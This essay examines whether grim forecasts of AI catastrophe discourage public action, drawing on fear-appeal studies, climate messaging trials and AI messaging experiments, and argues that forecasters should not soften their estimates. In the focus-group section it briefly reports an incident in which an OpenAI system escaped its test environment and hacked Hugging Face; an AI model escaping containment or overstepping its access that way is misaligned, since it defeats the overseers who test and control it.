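Anyone who accuses pessimists of bringing about the disaster has to believe that people could have prevented it, so Tom can't make that accusation. Ines thinks that even a serious effort by everyone would add about two percentage points to humanity's chances, so on her view gloomy forecasts can't lower them by more than that.

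The result also depends on people trying harder when the odds look better. Suppose instead that they try harder when the odds look worse. Say 900 people try when the forecast is 20% or lower, and the number falls by 40 for each point above that, down to 100 at 40% or higher. A forecast of 10% would then lead 900 people to try, which would raise the chance of survival to 50%. The forecast would prove too low, as the forecaster presumably hoped. A forecast of 50% would lead only 100 people to try, and the chance would be 10%. If people always reacted to the latest forecast, they would alternate between years of alarm and years of complacency.

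A warning that works can look like a false alarm afterwards. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored the year as two digits. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. Pinker concludes that the danger was never great, because many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no trouble either. Comparing those who prepared with those who didn't is the right way to tell a false alarm from a successful warning, but it won't work for human extinction because there is only one humanity to observe.

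*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that warnings about AI have already prompted action. In its model, accepting a moratorium is in a country's own best interest once losing control of AI would harm it enough, so governments should become more willing to cooperate as they come to fear losing control. The paper cites the 2023 pause letter, which gathered over 30,000 signatures. Later that year, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and by May 2024 several governments had agreed to link their new AI safety institutes in a network.

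The letter may not have caused what followed, because ChatGPT had given governments separate reasons to pay attention. Declaring concern also takes little effort. But if grim warnings mainly produced apathy, activity would probably have fallen after 2023, and instead it rose.

### What fear does, and what it needs

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. In a 2015 meta-analysis of the experiments, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals usually moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The appeals worked better when people were also told what they could do about the danger and assured that they could do it. The researchers found no conditions under which frightening people reliably backfired.

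This counts against the simplest version of Pinker's charge, but a health campaign has an advantage over a warning about AI. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer, whereas a voter who writes to her MP about AI hardly changes her own risk of dying. Campaigners can truthfully tell her only that many people acting together might succeed, and she may doubt that enough others will act.

Climate change is closer in this respect, since nobody can fix it alone. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested a range of short climate messages and exercises in 63 countries. The gloomy material made people more willing to share information about climate change, but it also made them do less of a tedious task that got real trees planted. None of the messages or exercises made people do more of the task, and several besides the gloomy one made them do less. So the drop may be due less to despair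 than to people being tired or bored after the first exercise.

A newer experiment found a similar gap between feeling and action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a person in the future, or one that seemed to come from their own future child. Both kinds of letter made parents more concerned for future generations than the report did, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

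The climate experiments are a good reason to distrust any study of AI messages that measures only how worried people feel or what they would share. But the experiments can't show how much a grim message about AI would discourage people, because the two subjects differ. Most people have already heard a great deal about climate change and know where they stand. Climate damage also comes by degrees, so preventing some warming helps even after it is too late to prevent the rest, whereas someone who thinks it is too late to prevent extinction has nothing left to save. A few minutes of reading online about either subject may also affect people quite differently from years of alarming headlines.

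### Experiments with messages about AI

Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, describes the most direct test. In the experiment, 1,200 Americans read either nothing about AI risk or one of three articles. All three explained how AI could cause a catastrophe, but one described only the dangers, another stressed promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

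The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. The share who rated it "extremely high" was 2% in the control group and 9% among those who read it. If the groups were equal in size, that is a rise from about six people to about 27. The readers didn't become apathetic, at least in what they told the survey:

- All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article did best, but the differences between the three were too small to be statistically significant.
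- The frightening article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to support one.
- After either the frightening or the hopeful article, people were slightly more likely to say that they would read about the risks or start a conversation about them.

The hopeful article's slight lead on regulation came partly from readers who thought regulation would work. This fits what Tannenbaum and colleagues found about telling people what they can do. Johanna advises caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and this was her first study of this kind. Each mood had only one article, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The survey also recorded intentions rather than actions, and in the climate trial the two moved in opposite directions.

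Smaller studies also found more concern and no sign that people gave up, though none could easily have detected this. In a small pilot by Wilson, people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56% were at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, the audience left more pessimistic and more inclined to call the risk a global priority, with 96% agreeing by the end. The people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates the most. But the study had no comparison group, Soares was both co-author and speaker, and people could agree that the risk was a priority without having to do anything about it.

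AI experts' views changed less. When Field gave them readings on safety, they became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Their effort would matter most in the model, and nobody has shown that grim forecasts make them work either more or less.

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested scripts on conservative and liberal focus groups, whose members turned a dial to record their reactions. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, warnings from Altman, Amodei and Musk persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of how OpenAI's system had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe then seemed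 plausible to people who would otherwise have dismissed it as science fiction.

Many people in the groups didn't believe the warning until they heard about a real incident, whereas Pinker describes people who accept that disaster is coming and lose heart. The groups also supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Some liberals doubted that such rules would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" That doubt might discourage people more than a high p(doom) would. Engagious gives no sample sizes, and a focus group can't show how common these reactions are.

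Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, offer campaigners a more pessimistic account. They say that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation, mainly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. The first reason is close to what Pinker fears, but the other two would keep people from taking the danger seriously at all. After testing messages on 1,063 people, the researchers recommend talking about harms closer to home. The Centre for Future Generations' summary, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, singles out jobs and children. Several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they know the problem well but also have a stake in finding a message that works.

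None of this measures whether the public thinks anyone can still steer AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira and Constantinides, 2025) compared a sample of Americans chosen to resemble the population with 100 prominent people in AI. The public feared AI getting out of control, while the prominent people talked more about regulation. But someone may fear losing control of AI because she thinks people still have it. Most people in Devlin's UK survey thought AI was hard or impossible to avoid, but they may still think it can be controlled, just as someone who can't avoid cars may still believe in speed limits. A more useful poll would ask people how likely they think a disaster is, whether they think governments could prevent it, and what they have done about it in the past year. If people with higher estimates had done less, mostly because they thought nobody could prevent the disaster,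 that would be better evidence for Pinker than the 2013 survey.

### Whether to soften a grim estimate

If better experiments did show that grim estimates discourage people, a forecaster who puts p(doom) at 90% might be tempted to say 50%, hoping to keep more people working on the problem.

Pinker grants that people's emotions are "irrelevant if the risks are real". They should not affect what a forecaster believes, though perhaps they should affect how she presents it. Her listeners will use her estimate to decide whether to borrow money for a degree, whom to vote for and what risks to accept for their children. If she gives them a false estimate because she thinks it will make them behave better, she is making some of those decisions for them.

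An expert who says 10% when she means 30% probably couldn't keep it secret for long. Once people learned that experts do this, they would triple every estimate, and an expert who really meant 10% would have no way to say so. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to offering false hope. The same reasoning applies to exaggeration, so a campaigner who privately says 10% shouldn't publicly say 50% to get people to protest.

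Softening grim forecasts might not work. In Johanna's experiment, the frightening article won the most support for a pause. And according to Scientific American, some progressives worry that acknowledging progress makes people complacent.

The self-fulfilling model seems to offer a better excuse. If a forecaster announces 50% and people believe her, 900 of them try and the chance really is 50%, so it's hard to call her a liar. This is James's leap with a thousand people instead of one climber. But she would have to know how people react to forecasts, and the experiments so far don't show this. If people are more likely to try when the danger looks greater, most of them won't try after hearing 50%, and the chance will be only 10%.

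She could avoid the gamble by publishing both numbers, about 50% if most people help and about 10% if hardly anyone does. That forecast is true however people react, and it shows them what their effort would achieve, which a single p(doom) doesn't. A forecaster who thinks the two numbers are 2% and 1% should say so too, even though that will inspire fewer people.

One argument for choosing what to emphasize is that nobody can mention everything. A doctor with bad news doesn't have to open with the survival rate, and she may spend most of the appointment on treatment. Campaigners can likewise begin with jobs and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues advise, if they believe what they say about those subjects. Engagious recommends an order that leaves out nothing important: present problems, then recent incidents, then catastrophe and what government could do about it.

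Leaving extinction out altogether would be harder to defend. It might make little difference to support for testing and incident reports, because the focus groups supported those anyway. But a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI would be very expensive, and worries about jobs or screen time would hardly justify it. If campaigners want people to accept that cost, they'll have to explain that the halt is meant to prevent extinction. Otherwise they might win a law that protects office workers without addressing superintelligence.

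One way to judge a choice of emphasis is to ask whether listeners would feel deceived if they later learned what the speaker believed. Marta can spend most of her time before the parliamentary committee on the abilities her tests have found and on a law to hold back models that fail, and the members wouldn't feel deceived. But they would if one of them asked how likely she thought disaster was and she said it was too early to tell. She should answer 90%, and then say how much lower she thinks the risk would be with the law.
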